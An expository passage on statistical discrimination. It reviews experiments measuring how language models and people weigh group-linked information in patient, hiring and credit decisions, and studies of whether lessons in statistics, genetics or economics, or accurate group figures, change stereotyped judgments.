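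To find out how much reliance the evidence justified, Wu and Xiao fitted a Bayesian linear regression to the same eighty patients. It assumes that risk is a weighted sum of the twelve numbers plus some noise, and that each weight is probably near zero. Fitting then moves each weight towards the values that best explain the patients' risk scores. A number unrelated to risk gets a weight near zero, unless it happens to correlate with risk among these eighty patients. They tested the regression with the same replacements, so its reliance is measured on the same scale as the models'.

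When the four numbers contributed nothing to risk, the regression's average reliance on them was zero. The language models' reliance was 21 points for Claude, 24 for DeepSeek, 25 for Qwen and 29 for GPT. A patient's hidden group therefore affected who got priority, although it did not affect who was sicker. This resembles base-rate intrusion in people, except that the models were given only indirect signs of the group.

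Wu and Xiao next made the four numbers informative in three steps. They measured GPT twice more at each level, and the table gives the average of those two runs:

| Contribution of the group-linked numbers to risk | Reliance of the regression (points) | Reliance of GPT-5.6 Terra (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21 |
| Weak | 4 | 26 |
| Medium | 13 | 31 |
| Strong | 23 | 28 |

A slope of 1 would mean that a model's reliance rose as much as the regression's. GPT's slope in these repeated runs was 0.28. In the main comparison, which used one run per level, no model's slope exceeded 0.15. The pooled slope for the other three models was 0.05, so their reliance rose by one point when the regression's rose by 20.

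DeepSeek's reliance on the group-linked numbers was 24 points when the right figure was 0 and 21 points when it was 23. Its reliance changed little, so it was about right in the second case only because the evidence had changed. A test that checked only whether the group-linked numbers changed DeepSeek's decisions would have given nearly the same result both times.

Wu and Xiao gave the regression an advantage by specifying that risk was a weighted sum and how much noise to expect. That might explain some of the difference when the numbers were informative, but it hardly explains heavy reliance on numbers that predicted nothing. In a further test with Claude, they built the eighty examples so that each group-linked number had exactly zero correlation with risk, and gave the numbers names from neighbourhood and working life. Claude's reliance was still 16 points.

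### Higher numbers look like greater need

Part of the explanation seems to be that the models treat a larger number as a sign of greater need. Wu and Xiao tested this by sorting each group-linked number into four bands, labeled level 1 to level 4 in one version and with arbitrary two-letter codes in the other. Both versions contained the same information, and the bands contributed nothing to risk in either.

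| Model | Reliance with levels 1 to 4 (points) | Reliance with arbitrary codes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 |

All four models relied more on the ordered levels, though for DeepSeek the difference could be due to chance. Income bands, credit tiers and neighbourhood deprivation scores are all ordered and often differ between groups, so the same tendency could matter with real records.

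Wu and Xiao tested only Claude on real hospital records, asking it to choose which of two discharged diabetes patients to telephone first. Changing a patient's insurer and admission source, which have no natural order, to values typical of the other race moved Claude's choices by only 0.2 points. But when they gave the insurer a real connection to risk and switched a patient from a private insurer to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, Claude's choices moved by 40 points, while the true rule justified a change of 10.

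Checking accuracy would not have revealed these errors. In two versions of the six-number task, Claude misranked 27% and 26% of pairs, but its reliance was +10 points in one version and −8 in the other.

Claude could not work out the weights of the scoring rule from eighty cases. In another check, the prompt stated the rule with all its weights, and Claude then applied it almost perfectly and did not rely on the worthless numbers at all. A hospital that has eighty scored patients can fit a regression itself, but it would then face the same problem that remained unsolved with the bail models.

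### Gaps in ratings of résumés

Most research on language models and discrimination uses the method of correspondence studies, testing whether a model rates matched applicants differently. The results in 2026 are mixed.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models about 24,000 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced applicants with distinctively white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Every model released since 2024 either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. The pattern for men and women was similar. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked eighteen models to rate applications for credit, a job and a flat that stated each applicant's race, sex and education.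 In all three settings, white men without degrees received the lowest ratings on average and Black women with degrees the highest, with a gap of about 3 to 4 points out of 100.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found that five mostly older models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for male versions of the same résumés. Part of that gap came from wording the researchers had added, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women.

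None of these gaps shows whether a model used group information correctly, because the applicants are invented and have no outcomes. Chupilkin's credit applicants all had the same income, debts and credit score. To know the right gap in their ratings, a lender would need to know whether one group repays less often among real people with those same figures. If so, a lower rating for that group might be accurate statistical discrimination, but otherwise it is a mistake. Equal ratings could also be wrong, since they may leave out information that does predict repayment.

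How to judge the salary estimates also depends on the question. If men earn more than women with the same record, a higher estimate for a man may be an accurate forecast, but an employer who used it to set pay would continue the gap.

The reversal that Gao and colleagues found is more informative, because the models judged the same profiles for the same jobs and the facts about Black and white workers did not change between generations of models. It is hard to see how gaps in opposite directions could both be correct uses of the same facts. Gao and colleagues suspect that the developers' later training of the models, which shapes how they respond, caused the reversal, but they did not test this.

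*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate was known to be better. The researchers wrote a résumé that met every requirement in a real job advertisement, then made a second version by removing some required qualifications or adding some preferred ones. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate 96% of the time, and many other models did worse. When two candidates were equally qualified and differed only in signs of race or sex, models that could declare a tie often chose one candidate anyway.

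This test measures how well a model uses individual evidence. It makes race and sex irrelevant, so it assumes that the right weight on group membership is zero. Wu and Xiao could measure the right weight only because they had generated the patients' risk themselves, which no employer can do for real applicants.

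## Teaching statistics, genetics and economics

In Wu and Xiao's experiment, Claude could not work out the scoring rule from eighty patients but applied it almost perfectly once the prompt stated it. People have the further difficulty of noticing that a rule applies. Someone can pass an exam on sampling and still judge a whole town by two rude waiters, because the situation does not resemble an exam question.

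Psychologists long doubted that teaching abstract rules could change everyday thinking. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, trace this doubt to Edward Thorndike, who found in the early 1900s that practicing one task, such as crossing out letters, did little to improve performance on a similar one, such as crossing out parts of speech. Nisbett and his colleagues thought statistics might be an exception because people already have a rough, intuitive version of some of its rules.

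### Learning to distrust small samples

One of those rules is the law of large numbers. The larger a random sample is, the more closely it tends to match the whole population. Suppose one waiter in five is rude in every town. A traveller who meets two waiters in each town will find both of them rude in 1 town out of 25, and may conclude that the people there are rude. If the traveller met twenty waiters in each town, at least half would be rude in only about 1 town in 400.

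Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tested a 25-minute lesson on this law with 347 adults and high school students from suburban New Jersey. One group read a four-page explanation and watched the experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from a glass urn of gumballs, 70% of them blue. A second group read three everyday problems with worked answers, and a third did both. For comparison, a fourth group read only a one-sentence definition of the law and a fifth had no preparation.

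Everyone then wrote answers to a set of everyday problems. In one, a man called Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better.

| Preparation | Answers that used a statistical idea | Share of those answers that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
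| Explanation and urn | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Explanation, urn and examples | 64% | 71% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all answers that used statistics well, which doubled from 23% with no preparation to 46% with the full lesson. The definition alone made little difference, so the lesson did more than remind people that statistics might be useful. But on three of the seven problems in which the sample was already large enough, about 16% of trained participants wrongly called it too small, compared with about 10% of untrained ones.

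The type of problem mattered as much as the lesson did. Across all the groups, 75% of answers used a statistical idea when the problem obviously involved chance, as in a lottery. The figure was 48% for measurable things, such as sports results, and 33% for personal judgments, such as whether a student would like a college. The lesson raised all three by similar amounts, so personal judgments, which include opinions about a stranger's character, still had the lowest rate.

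In a second experiment, undergraduates who studied examples of one type of problem did about as well on the other types. Fong and colleagues caution that testing them right after the lesson probably made the learning look more general than it was.

They therefore also tested students who did not know they were being tested. A caller who claimed to be surveying opinions on sport telephoned 193 men enrolled in an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan, half of them in the first week of term and half in the last. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year, the player voted the best newcomer, usually does worse the next year. A statistical answer is that an exceptional season is partly luck, which seldom recurs. The share of students who gave this kind of answer rose from 16% in the first week to 37% in the last. On a question about early-season batting averages,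 it rose from 50% to 70%. On two other questions the course made no difference, and Fong and colleagues could not explain why.

Of the four experiments, this one gives the best evidence that a course can affect thinking outside the classroom, since nothing about the call suggested statistics. But 63% of the students still gave no statistical answer to the baseball question in the last week of the course. The experiment also had no comparison group that spent the term studying something else, and no later call to check how long the effect lasted.

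The baseball question resembles the one an employer faces in hiring. A newcomer's season, like a test score, reflects both ability and luck, so the best forecast for the next season lies between this year's record and the average player's. The employer in Aigner and Cain's model uses the same formula, with the group average in place of the league average. A student who has learned this idea and knows the averages of two applicants' groups may therefore start to rate the two differently even when their scores are equal.

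### Which subjects teach it

Longer training seems to have larger effects. Fong and colleagues asked undergraduates and scientists why a traveller who returns to a restaurant after a superb first meal is usually disappointed. About 5% of undergraduates who had never taken a statistics course mentioned that the first meal might have been a lucky one, compared with 80% of scientists at a research laboratory, nearly all of whom had doctorates. But scientists differ from undergraduates in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

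Lehman and colleagues tested first-year graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at Michigan and retested some of them two years later. One question described a claim that bald eagles were becoming more common, based on an annual bird count that had recorded 35% more of them. Students did well if they saw that a similar rise in sightings of other birds would undermine the claim, since it would suggest that more people were watching.

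Psychology students improved a great deal on questions about samples and misleading comparisons, and medical students improved substantially. Law and chemistry students showed no reliable improvement. Two more years of study alone do not explain these differences, because all four groups gained slightly in verbal reasoning, by 4% to 14%. Practice with the test does not explain them either, because 129 other medical students who took it twice within six weeks did no better the second time.

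Lehman and colleagues think the reason is that psychologists and doctors study causes that work only some of the time, whereas chemists mostly do not. Psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, gained less, which fits this explanation, because more of them were in branches such as physiological psychology, and those students hardly improved. However, students choose their own subjects, so future psychologists may have been readier to learn this kind of reasoning, although the four groups who took both tests started at about the same level. Only 18 chemistry students took both tests.

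### Counting people

Bayes' rule is harder to teach than the law of large numbers, because people have less intuition to build on. In 2001 the psychologists Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer published *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*, which compared two kinds of computer tutorial. One taught people to put percentages into the formula. The other taught them to turn the percentages into counts of people, as in the insurance example, where a check flags 16 of 20 false claims and 98 of 980 honest ones.

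People from both tutorials could apply what they had learned to new problems. Those who had learned to use counts improved more at first and kept more of their improvement in the following weeks. In later experiments with medical students, practice with counts on simple problems also helped with harder ones that involved several pieces of evidence.

Such a tutorial would rightly make the insurance investigator who neglects base rates less suspicious of customers in both regions, but it would also open a gap in suspicion between the regions. A researcher who measured only that gap would conclude that the tutorial had caused discrimination.

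Each tutorial problem also states the base rate and how often the evidence is misleading. Investigators at work are not given these figures, and without them they cannot do the same counting.

### Probation officers

Fong, Lurigio and Stalans (1990), in *Improving Probation Decisions Through Statistical Training*, taught the law of large numbers to newly appointed probation officers, whose work involves judging individuals. Like most people, new officers tend to give base rates too little weight and the details of a case too much. The trained officers used statistical reasoning more often than untrained officers in written answers to problems about probation.

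In a second study, officers predicted whether the offenders in ten realistic cases would commit another crime. Training made them use base rates more, but only in high-risk cases.

For example, suppose 60% of offenders with one kind of record reoffend and 20% of those with another kind do. In both groups, people who will reoffend are half as likely as the others to make a good impression in an interview. By Bayes' rule, an offender who makes a good impression has a 43% risk of reoffending if he is in the first group and an 11% risk if he is in the second. An officer who relied on the interview alone might put both at 30%. Training that worked for everyone would raise the first estimate to 43% and lower the second to 11%. Training that worked only in high-risk cases would raise the first and leave the second at 30%, so the low-risk man would not benefit from his group's lower reoffending rate.

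This study comes closer than the classroom experiments to decisions about individuals. The training moved the officers' predictions towards the group figure, which is the right correction for people who neglect base rates. But the officers made these predictions on paper, and the study did not measure whether they treated members of different social groups differently.

### Adjusting for unequal circumstances

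In all these lessons, the group figure is given. But people also form impressions of groups from what they see, and one group may face harder conditions than another. For example, two groups could be equally good at puzzles while one receives mostly easy puzzles and the other mostly hard ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzles solved | 24 of 30 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Hard puzzles solved | 3 of 10 (30%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
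| All puzzles solved | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 17 of 40 (42.5%) |

An observer who remembers only the totals will think that group A is much better. The totals are accurate, but they mix the groups' skill with the difficulty of the puzzles. To separate the two, the observer can compare the groups on easy puzzles and then on hard ones, or work out how each group would do with the same mix of puzzles. With 20 puzzles of each kind, each group would solve 22 of 40, or 55%. Statisticians do this with analysis of covariance, which compares groups after adjusting for a measured difference in their circumstances.

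Schaller and O'Brien (1992), in *'Intuitive Analysis of Covariance' and Group Stereotype Formation*, found that people often fail to make this adjustment and so form mistaken impressions of groups. People did better when they had more time, and when the researchers drew their attention to the difference in circumstances. Drawing their attention to it resembles the rewording that almost closed the gap between male and female nurses without any teaching.

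Mark Schaller and other co-authors then tried teaching students the adjustment, as reported in *Training in Statistical Reasoning Inhibits the Formation of Erroneous Group Stereotypes* (1996). Students who had learned the logic of analysis of covariance formed more accurate impressions of groups whose members had faced unequal conditions.

This is the most direct test of whether a statistics lesson can prevent a false stereotype, but it measured what students believed about the groups, not how they treated a member of one. Such beliefs would affect treatment if an employer used the formula for estimating ability. For example, if the employer thought the groups' success rates were 67.5% and 42.5% and used a test of reliability 0.6, two applicants from different groups with the same test result would receive estimates 10 points apart, because the formula gives the 25-point gap a weight of 0.4.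 After the lesson, the estimates would be equal. But an employer who already ignored the group averages would treat the applicants equally both before and after the lesson.

The lesson can also mislead students who learn how to adjust a comparison but not when to do so. For example, a company might pay £30,000 for junior jobs and £60,000 for senior ones, and promote three-quarters of its men but only a quarter of its equally able women. The men would earn £52,500 on average and the women £37,500. An analyst who adjusted for seniority would find no difference in pay between men and women, because the adjustment removes the effect of the unfair promotions. Adjusting for the difficulty of the puzzles is right because the question is about the groups' ability, and difficulty has nothing to do with that ability.

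Most real stereotypes are also about groups whose circumstances nobody has recorded so clearly. The French grocery chain's averages, for example, hid the effect of biased managers.

### Genetics lessons about race

People who see a difference between groups but overlook the groups' different circumstances often attribute the difference to something inherent in the members. *Genetic essentialism*, a strong form of this habit, is the belief that members of a race share genes that make them alike, that races are genetically separate, and that genes therefore cause most of the differences between races. *Genomics Literacy Matters*, by Donovan, Weindling and colleagues, cites an estimate that about 20% of non-Black Americans hold this belief.

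The belief comes from a statistical mistake. Any two people differ in roughly 0.1% of their DNA. Geneticists can divide this variation, like variation in test scores, into a part within geographic populations and a part between them. About 95% is within populations and 5% between them. *Humane genomics education can reduce racism* (Donovan, Weindling and colleagues, 2024) reports that American high school students and adults put the share between populations at 37% on average. The share between dog breeds is 27% to 33%, so people think races are more genetically distinct than dog breeds actually are.

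Ordinary biology lessons can make this worse. In several earlier randomized trials, pupils who learned that sickle cell anaemia is more common among Black people and cystic fibrosis among white people came to believe more strongly in genetic essentialism. Many came to think that most members of one race carry a gene variant that nobody in the other race has, although no such variant exists. They then became more likely to think that genes explain racial gaps in education. These pupils had learned true base rates but misread them as descriptions of everyone in the group. A customer makes the same mistake on hearing that false insurance claims are twice as common in one region and concluding that its residents are cheats.

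Donovan and colleagues designed lessons to prevent this. Pupils learned how much human genetic variation lies within and between populations. They also learned that complex traits depend on many genes and on the environment, and that researchers cannot easily separate the effects of the two because people inherit their surroundings along with their genes.

If a gardener sows seed from one mixed bag in two fields, one with rich soil and one with poor soil, genes will explain much of the variation in height within each field, but the difference in average height between the fields will come entirely from the soil. In the same way, genes can influence a trait within each of two groups without explaining any of the gap between them, especially where racism has given the groups different surroundings. In the puzzle example, difficulty corresponds to soil.

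### What the genetics lessons changed

The trial ran from 2019 to 2022 with 1,063 biology students, 15 teachers and 51 classrooms in six American states. Donovan and colleagues randomly chose half of each teacher's classes to have three weeks of the new lessons followed by three weeks of basic genetics, such as Mendel's laws of inheritance. The other half had them in the reverse order. After the first three weeks, the two sets of classes differed as follows:

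| Questionnaire | New lessons compared with basic genetics |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of genomics | +0.50 |
| Belief that races are genetically separate | −2.57 |
| Explaining complex traits by genes | −1.39 |
| Explaining complex traits by the environment | +1.28 |
| Belief in genetic essentialism | −0.24 |
| Belief that race is a social construction | +0.35 |
| Belief that race no longer matters | No clear change |

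The other classes showed the same changes when their turn came. The numbers appear to be points on each questionnaire's own scale, so they cannot be compared with one another. Donovan and colleagues give a more useful estimate, that the teaching changes belief in genetic essentialism in one student out of 14, or about two in a class of 30. The margin of error runs from one student in 8 to one in 131, or from nearly four students in a class to fewer than one.

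Students might have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted. The researchers checked for this before the lessons with a list experiment, in which some people receive a list of harmless statements, others receive the same list plus a sensitive one, and everybody reports only how many they agree with. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives an estimate of the share who agree with the sensitive statement. The researchers found no sign that students were hiding essentialist beliefs. But students could still have learned which answers were welcome during the three weeks of lessons that followed.

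The teachers had 40 hours of training, which few schools could provide. The researchers therefore gave 1,001 undergraduates at the University of California a 60-minute online lesson and found similar changes in belief. The changes seemed to come mostly from learning how genetic variation is divided within and between groups, and less from learning about the many causes of complex traits. Two earlier school trials give this some support. Donovan et al. randomly assigned 166 younger pupils to a week of lessons on either human genetic variation or climate variation. The later trial, reported in *Genomics Literacy Matters*, involved 721 high school students. A lesson on human genetic variation reduced essentialist belief, but more among students who already understood more genomics, so a single lesson may do least for the students who understand genomics least.

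The 95% figure corrects the idea that races do not overlap, but it does not show that two groups have the same average on any particular measure. If 5% of the variation in a test score lay between two groups of equal size, their averages would be nearly half a standard deviation apart, close to the gap between the groups averaging 100 and 105. The genetic figure is also an average over many places in the DNA, most of them unrelated to any given trait, so nobody can convert it into a gap in that trait. Students need the material about genes and environments to understand why a gap exists, even though the figure about variation does more to change their minds.

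The effect on how students would treat other people is less certain. These trials measured beliefs, although other research has linked genetic essentialism to hostility between groups and to opposition to policies that reduce racial inequality. An employer who learns that a gap in test scores comes from worse schools rather than genes still has a group average, and the formula for estimating ability uses that average whatever its cause. The new explanation changes the employer's view of whether the gap will last and whether training could close it. That could matter a great deal to a company deciding whom to train, but very little to one that needs a skilled worker immediately.

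### Reading that discrimination is rational

An economics course can explain the same formula and leave students with the impression that discrimination is sensible. In *The Idea of Statistical Discrimination and the Rationalization of Stereotypes*, András Tilcsik, who studies organizations at the University of Toronto, argues that the theory of statistical discrimination can both explain what managers do and help managers who learn it justify stereotypes.

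To test this, he recruited about 2,500 Americans with managerial experience and had each of them read one of four texts, according to a summary by the Institute for Gender and the Economy. The texts drew on college textbooks, articles and other accessible descriptions:

- Some participants read about statistical discrimination.
- Some read about statistical discrimination together with a critical commentary.
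- Some read about taste-based discrimination.
- Some read something unrelated.

They then answered questions about stereotypes and took part in a hiring simulation, in which they chose four of ten candidates. They saw each candidate's first name, university, main subject, grades and a summary of work experience.

Participants who read about statistical discrimination without the commentary found stereotyping more acceptable and stereotypes more accurate than the comparison groups did. The teams they chose were on average 45% women, whereas the comparison groups chose balanced teams. In teams of four, that is one fewer woman for every five teams. The gap remained after Tilcsik accounted for the candidates' subjects, grades and work experience. The commentary reduced the effect on both attitudes and hiring.

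In the theory, an employer gains from using a group average only if the average is right and the evidence about the individual is imperfect. The participants learned a reason for using group averages, but the summary includes no figure showing that women would do the job less well, so they evidently supplied one themselves. Learning the rule without the figures made them discriminate more. The false beliefs that Bohren and colleagues describe suggest that managers may often be in the same position.

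Tilcsik's study improves on the classroom trials by measuring choices between individual candidates. But participants chose in a simulation, straight after reading, and those who had just read that employers sensibly rely on group membership may have thought they were meant to do the same. The commentary may also have worked in more than one way. The summary suggests telling managers that beliefs about groups are often not based in fact, which is a point about accuracy, and that relying on them harms people who do not fit the stereotype, which is a point about fairness. An experiment that combines the two cannot show which one persuaded people. The difference matters for teaching because only the point about accuracy belongs naturally in a statistics course.

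Economists can still teach the theory despite this result. Aigner and Cain found the theory's consequences for equally able people disturbing, and a course would already include part of the commentary if it worked through their example of two applicants with the same ability and different chances.

### From lessons to decisions

None of these studies followed people from a statistics lesson to decisions about real applicants, tenants or defendants. The probation officers made predictions about written cases, the students in Schaller's experiments gave their impressions of groups, and Tilcsik's managers read about economics instead of learning to calculate.

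A trial to fill this gap would need a task with known answers, like the one in which recruiters predicted the performance of programmers whom researchers had already tested. The researchers would teach statistics to a random half of the recruiters and something unrelated to the rest. Weeks later, someone with no apparent connection to the lesson would ask them all to judge candidates, much as the caller asked the baseball question.

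The trial would have to be large. In the British experiment by Campos-Mercade and Mengel, participants hired about 40% of candidates and were 7 percentage points less likely to hire a woman than a man. Researchers would need roughly 25,000 hiring decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a lesson that halved this gap. Tilcsik's participants made about that many in total, if each choice of four people from ten counts as ten decisions.

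A large trial would not be enough, because the same lesson can move people in opposite directions. Suppose employers judge two applicants who both score 110 on a test but come from groups averaging 100 and 95. Employers who give the test half the weight it deserves rate the applicants 3.5 points apart, and those who take scores at face value rate them equally. With equal numbers of each kind of employer, the average gap is 1.75 points. After a perfect lesson, every employer rates the applicants 2 points apart. The average gap has risen by only a quarter of a point, so the lesson would seem to have done almost nothing, although it changed every employer's gap by at least 1.5 points. To detect this, the researchers would have to find out before the lesson which mistake each person makes.

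## Giving people better figures about groups

An employer who reasons correctly from a false group average needs the correct average more than a statistics lesson, and reading it takes only a few seconds. Researchers have tested what people do when they are given correct averages but not taught how to use them.

### Correcting a false average

Bohren and colleagues ran a hiring experiment alongside their review of the research on discrimination. They recruited 392 workers in the United States and 197 in India through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. They learned that the average worker had answered 36.95 questions correctly, and each saw 20 worker profiles. The profiles gave the worker's age, sex and country, along with trivia such as a favourite film, but not the worker's score. Employers then named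 the highest wage they would pay each worker.

The researchers then picked one of the profiles and drew a price at random. If the employer's offer was above the price, the employer paid the price and earned one cent for each question the worker had answered correctly. Otherwise, the employer hired nobody. An employer who doesn't mind risk does best by offering one cent for each correct answer they expect, because a higher offer risks paying more than the worker brings in and a lower one risks missing a profitable hire. A one-cent gap in offers therefore corresponds to a one-question gap in expected scores.

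After the 20 offers, employers guessed each group's average score. They then saw the true averages for men, women, Americans, Indians, and workers above and below 33, and made offers to 10 more workers.

| Comparison | True gap in average scores | Gap employers believed in | Gap in offers before seeing the figures (cents) | Gap in offers afterwards (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men ahead of women | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
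| Indians ahead of Americans | −0.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Younger ahead of older | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Employers thought Indian workers would outscore American ones by almost three questions. The Americans actually did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Giving employers the correct figures halved the gap in offers between the two nationalities. The gap fell by about four-fifths in an analysis that also adjusted for how generous each employer was.

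The same information made things worse for women. Employers had offered them about a cent less than men, and the gap grew by more than half after employers learned that women's average score was about three questions lower. In the adjusted analysis, the gap more than doubled, from 0.8 cents to 1.8. The gap in offers was still only about half as large as the true gap in scores, so employers who made full use of the figures would have offered women even less.

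Accurate figures reduce discrimination when people have exaggerated a difference and increase it when they have underestimated one. Nobody can say in advance which error is more common, because the studies Bordalo and colleagues reviewed found errors in both directions.

Bohren and colleagues also used the figures to test motives. Misinformed employers should change their offers when they see the true figures, while employers whose beliefs are a cover for dislike should not. Since offers moved towards the truth, Bohren and colleagues conclude that false beliefs caused most of the original discrimination. This is well supported for Americans, whom employers had badly underrated. But every employer saw the figures, so the study could only compare offers before and after, without a control group. Practice is unlikely to explain the change, because offers did not drift between the first ten and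 the second ten profiles. Some employers, however, may have changed their offers because they guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

The researchers also didn't ask employers for their beliefs again. Offers to Indian workers remained about a cent higher on average. Some employers may have doubted the figures, skimmed them or preferred Indian workers. The online experiment with Black and White workers suggested that people with the least accurate beliefs may doubt such figures the most.

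Group figures also had the largest possible role in this experiment, because employers knew nothing about any individual worker's ability. Correcting employers' beliefs about the two nationalities brought the believed gap 3.4 points closer to the true gap. If employers also had a test with a reliability of 0.6, they would give the group average a weight of only 0.4, so the same correction would change their estimates by 1.4 points.

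Outside the laboratory, figures about groups may be wrong. Bohren and colleagues cite evidence that police officers more often record a speed lower than the actual one for white drivers than for minority drivers, so speeding records exaggerate the difference between the groups. They also cite minority baseball pitchers who expected umpires to be biased against them and changed how they pitched, which lowered their measured performance. People given averages calculated from such records would have more precise beliefs about the groups, but those beliefs would still be false.

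Correcting a belief could increase discrimination even among people who had exaggerated the gap. An employer might believe that one group is much weaker but seldom think about it while reading applications. If a memo from human resources then shows that the gap is half as large as the employer thought, the belief becomes more accurate, but the employer now thinks about the gap with every applicant. Bohren and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

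### Who is in the top ten

The employers in Bohren's study received group averages, which already account for group size. Many published figures do not, because they describe the make-up of a successful few, such as a firm's partners or a competition's prizewinners.

Suppose 80 men and 20 women take a test, and the ten best scorers are 8 men and 2 women. One man in ten made the list, and so did one woman in ten. The list looks male because the pool is male. To compare the groups' chances, a reader has to divide one ratio by another:

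$$\frac{\text{men's chance of making the list}}{\text{women's chance of making the list}}=\frac{\text{men on the list}\,/\,\text{women on the list}}{\text{men in the pool}\,/\,\text{women in the pool}}$$

Here the ratio is 4 divided by 4, or 1, so men and women are equally likely to succeed. A reader who skips the division thinks men are four times as likely. Women would fill half the list only if they were four times as likely as men to make it.

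In *Statistical Discrimination Against Underrepresented Groups*, Hagmann, Sajons and Tinsley (2022) proposed that people who see how many top performers come from each group ignore each group's share of the pool, a form of base-rate neglect. True information about top performers therefore gives them false beliefs about smaller groups. The researchers later extended the work from two preregistered experiments to four, with 9,002 participants, in *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, published in *Management Science*.

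In Study 1, participants made hiring decisions with money at stake. The candidate pool had many more men than women, as some well-known industries do, and the two sexes performed equally well. Participants who learned the sex of the top performers became less likely to hire women. According to a summary by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hagmann works, this happened when four in five top performers were men and the pool had four times as many men as women. Because men made up the same share of the top performers as of the pool, the sex of the top performers was no evidence of a difference in ability.

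Study 2 tested whether participants were using the figures as an excuse to discriminate. The researchers concluded that participants had no wish to discriminate against any particular group, and that their choices came from an error in statistical reasoning. If that is right, the error will hurt whichever group is smaller. In nursing, for example, it would hurt men, because a list of the ten best performers would probably contain nine women.

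In Study 3, participants chose which information to see. They disproportionately chose information about top performers, although this information made their beliefs less accurate, and the discrimination persisted. The choice is understandable, since someone who wants to hire a top performer will want to know what top performers look like. But a company can't count on managers to find the useful figures themselves, just as Coffman and colleagues couldn't count on evaluators to buy cheap evidence about individuals.

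Study 4 used a pool of workers with the racial make-up of the United States, about 20% of them non-white. The non-white workers performed better than the white workers, but participants who saw the racial make-up of the top performers became less likely to hire non-white workers. A list of top performers can easily give the wrong impression, because most people on it can be white even when non-white workers are more likely to make it. For example, if the top ten from a pool of 80 white and 20 non-white workers includes 7 white and 3 non-white people, 15% of the non-white workers made the list but only 9% of the white workers did.

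The same mistake may explain a result from Campos-Mercade and Mengel's British experiment. Participants rated men above women after learning that most top performers were men, even though most of the test-takers were also men.

Such lists are even more misleading when the groups' averages really differ. When the groups that average 100 and 105 are the same size, three-quarters of the people who score above 120 come from the higher group. If the lower group makes up only a fifth of the pool, its share of those high scorers falls to about 8%. A reader who sees 92 high scorers from one group and 8 from the other is unlikely to guess that a random member of the lower group outscores a random member of the higher one 36% of the time.

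### Averages with and without the spread

An average accounts for group size but hides how much the members differ. In Holder and Xiong's first experiment, participants agreed more with explanations that blamed the people shown when pay appeared in bar charts than when each person appeared as a dot. Their later experiments tried to identify which feature of the charts mattered.

Experiment 2 replaced the bars with single dots at each group's average, in case the solid shape of a bar was misleading readers. Some participants saw only these averages, while others also saw the individuals or a *prediction interval*, a line showing the range in which most members of the group fall. The charts showed household income, literacy or life expectancy.

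Experiment 3 compared prediction intervals with *confidence intervals*, which show how precisely researchers know the average. If researchers test 100 people from each of the groups that average 100 and 105, the confidence intervals run from about 98 to 102 and from 103 to 107, so the groups look completely separate. The prediction intervals for the same data run from about 80 to 120 and from 85 to 125, and they overlap almost entirely.

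| Experiment | Participants | Chart that hid the spread | Chart it was compared with | Extra agreement with personal explanations (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 329 | Bars | One dot per person | 7.1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 434 | Averages only | Prediction intervals | 7.3 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 434 | Averages only | One dot per person | 5.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 281 | Confidence intervals | Prediction intervals | 5.1 | 0.04 |

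In Experiment 4, 266 participants saw charts with one dot per person, showing either 300 people in every group or groups of different sizes. Agreement did not differ between the two versions. A sample of this size could have missed a small effect, but the result suggests that the other findings don't depend on unrealistically equal group sizes.

The effects in the table are consistent, but part of each may have little to do with stereotypes. In Experiment 1, people who saw bars also agreed 3.7 points more with explanations based on outside causes, such as working in a more expensive restaurant. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, about half of the 7-point effect on personal explanations reflects a greater readiness to agree with any explanation. In Experiment 3, the effect on personal explanations was not reliably larger than the effect on outside ones.

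The measure has other weaknesses. The researchers wrote the explanations, so participants never had to come up with their own. Participants agreed less with every kind of explanation when the groups had racial labels instead of letters. They may have found explanations based on race unreasonable, or they may have hidden their views. Across the first experiment, people agreed with outside causes about 16 points more than with personal ones, so most were not inclined to blame the groups.

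No one in these experiments made a prediction or a decision about an individual. The formula for estimating ability gives one reason to expect that better figures would affect decisions too. Psychologists call judging by an average and overlooking the spread *distribution neglect*. An employer who does this will think a group's members are more alike than they are, and so will trust an individual's score too little.

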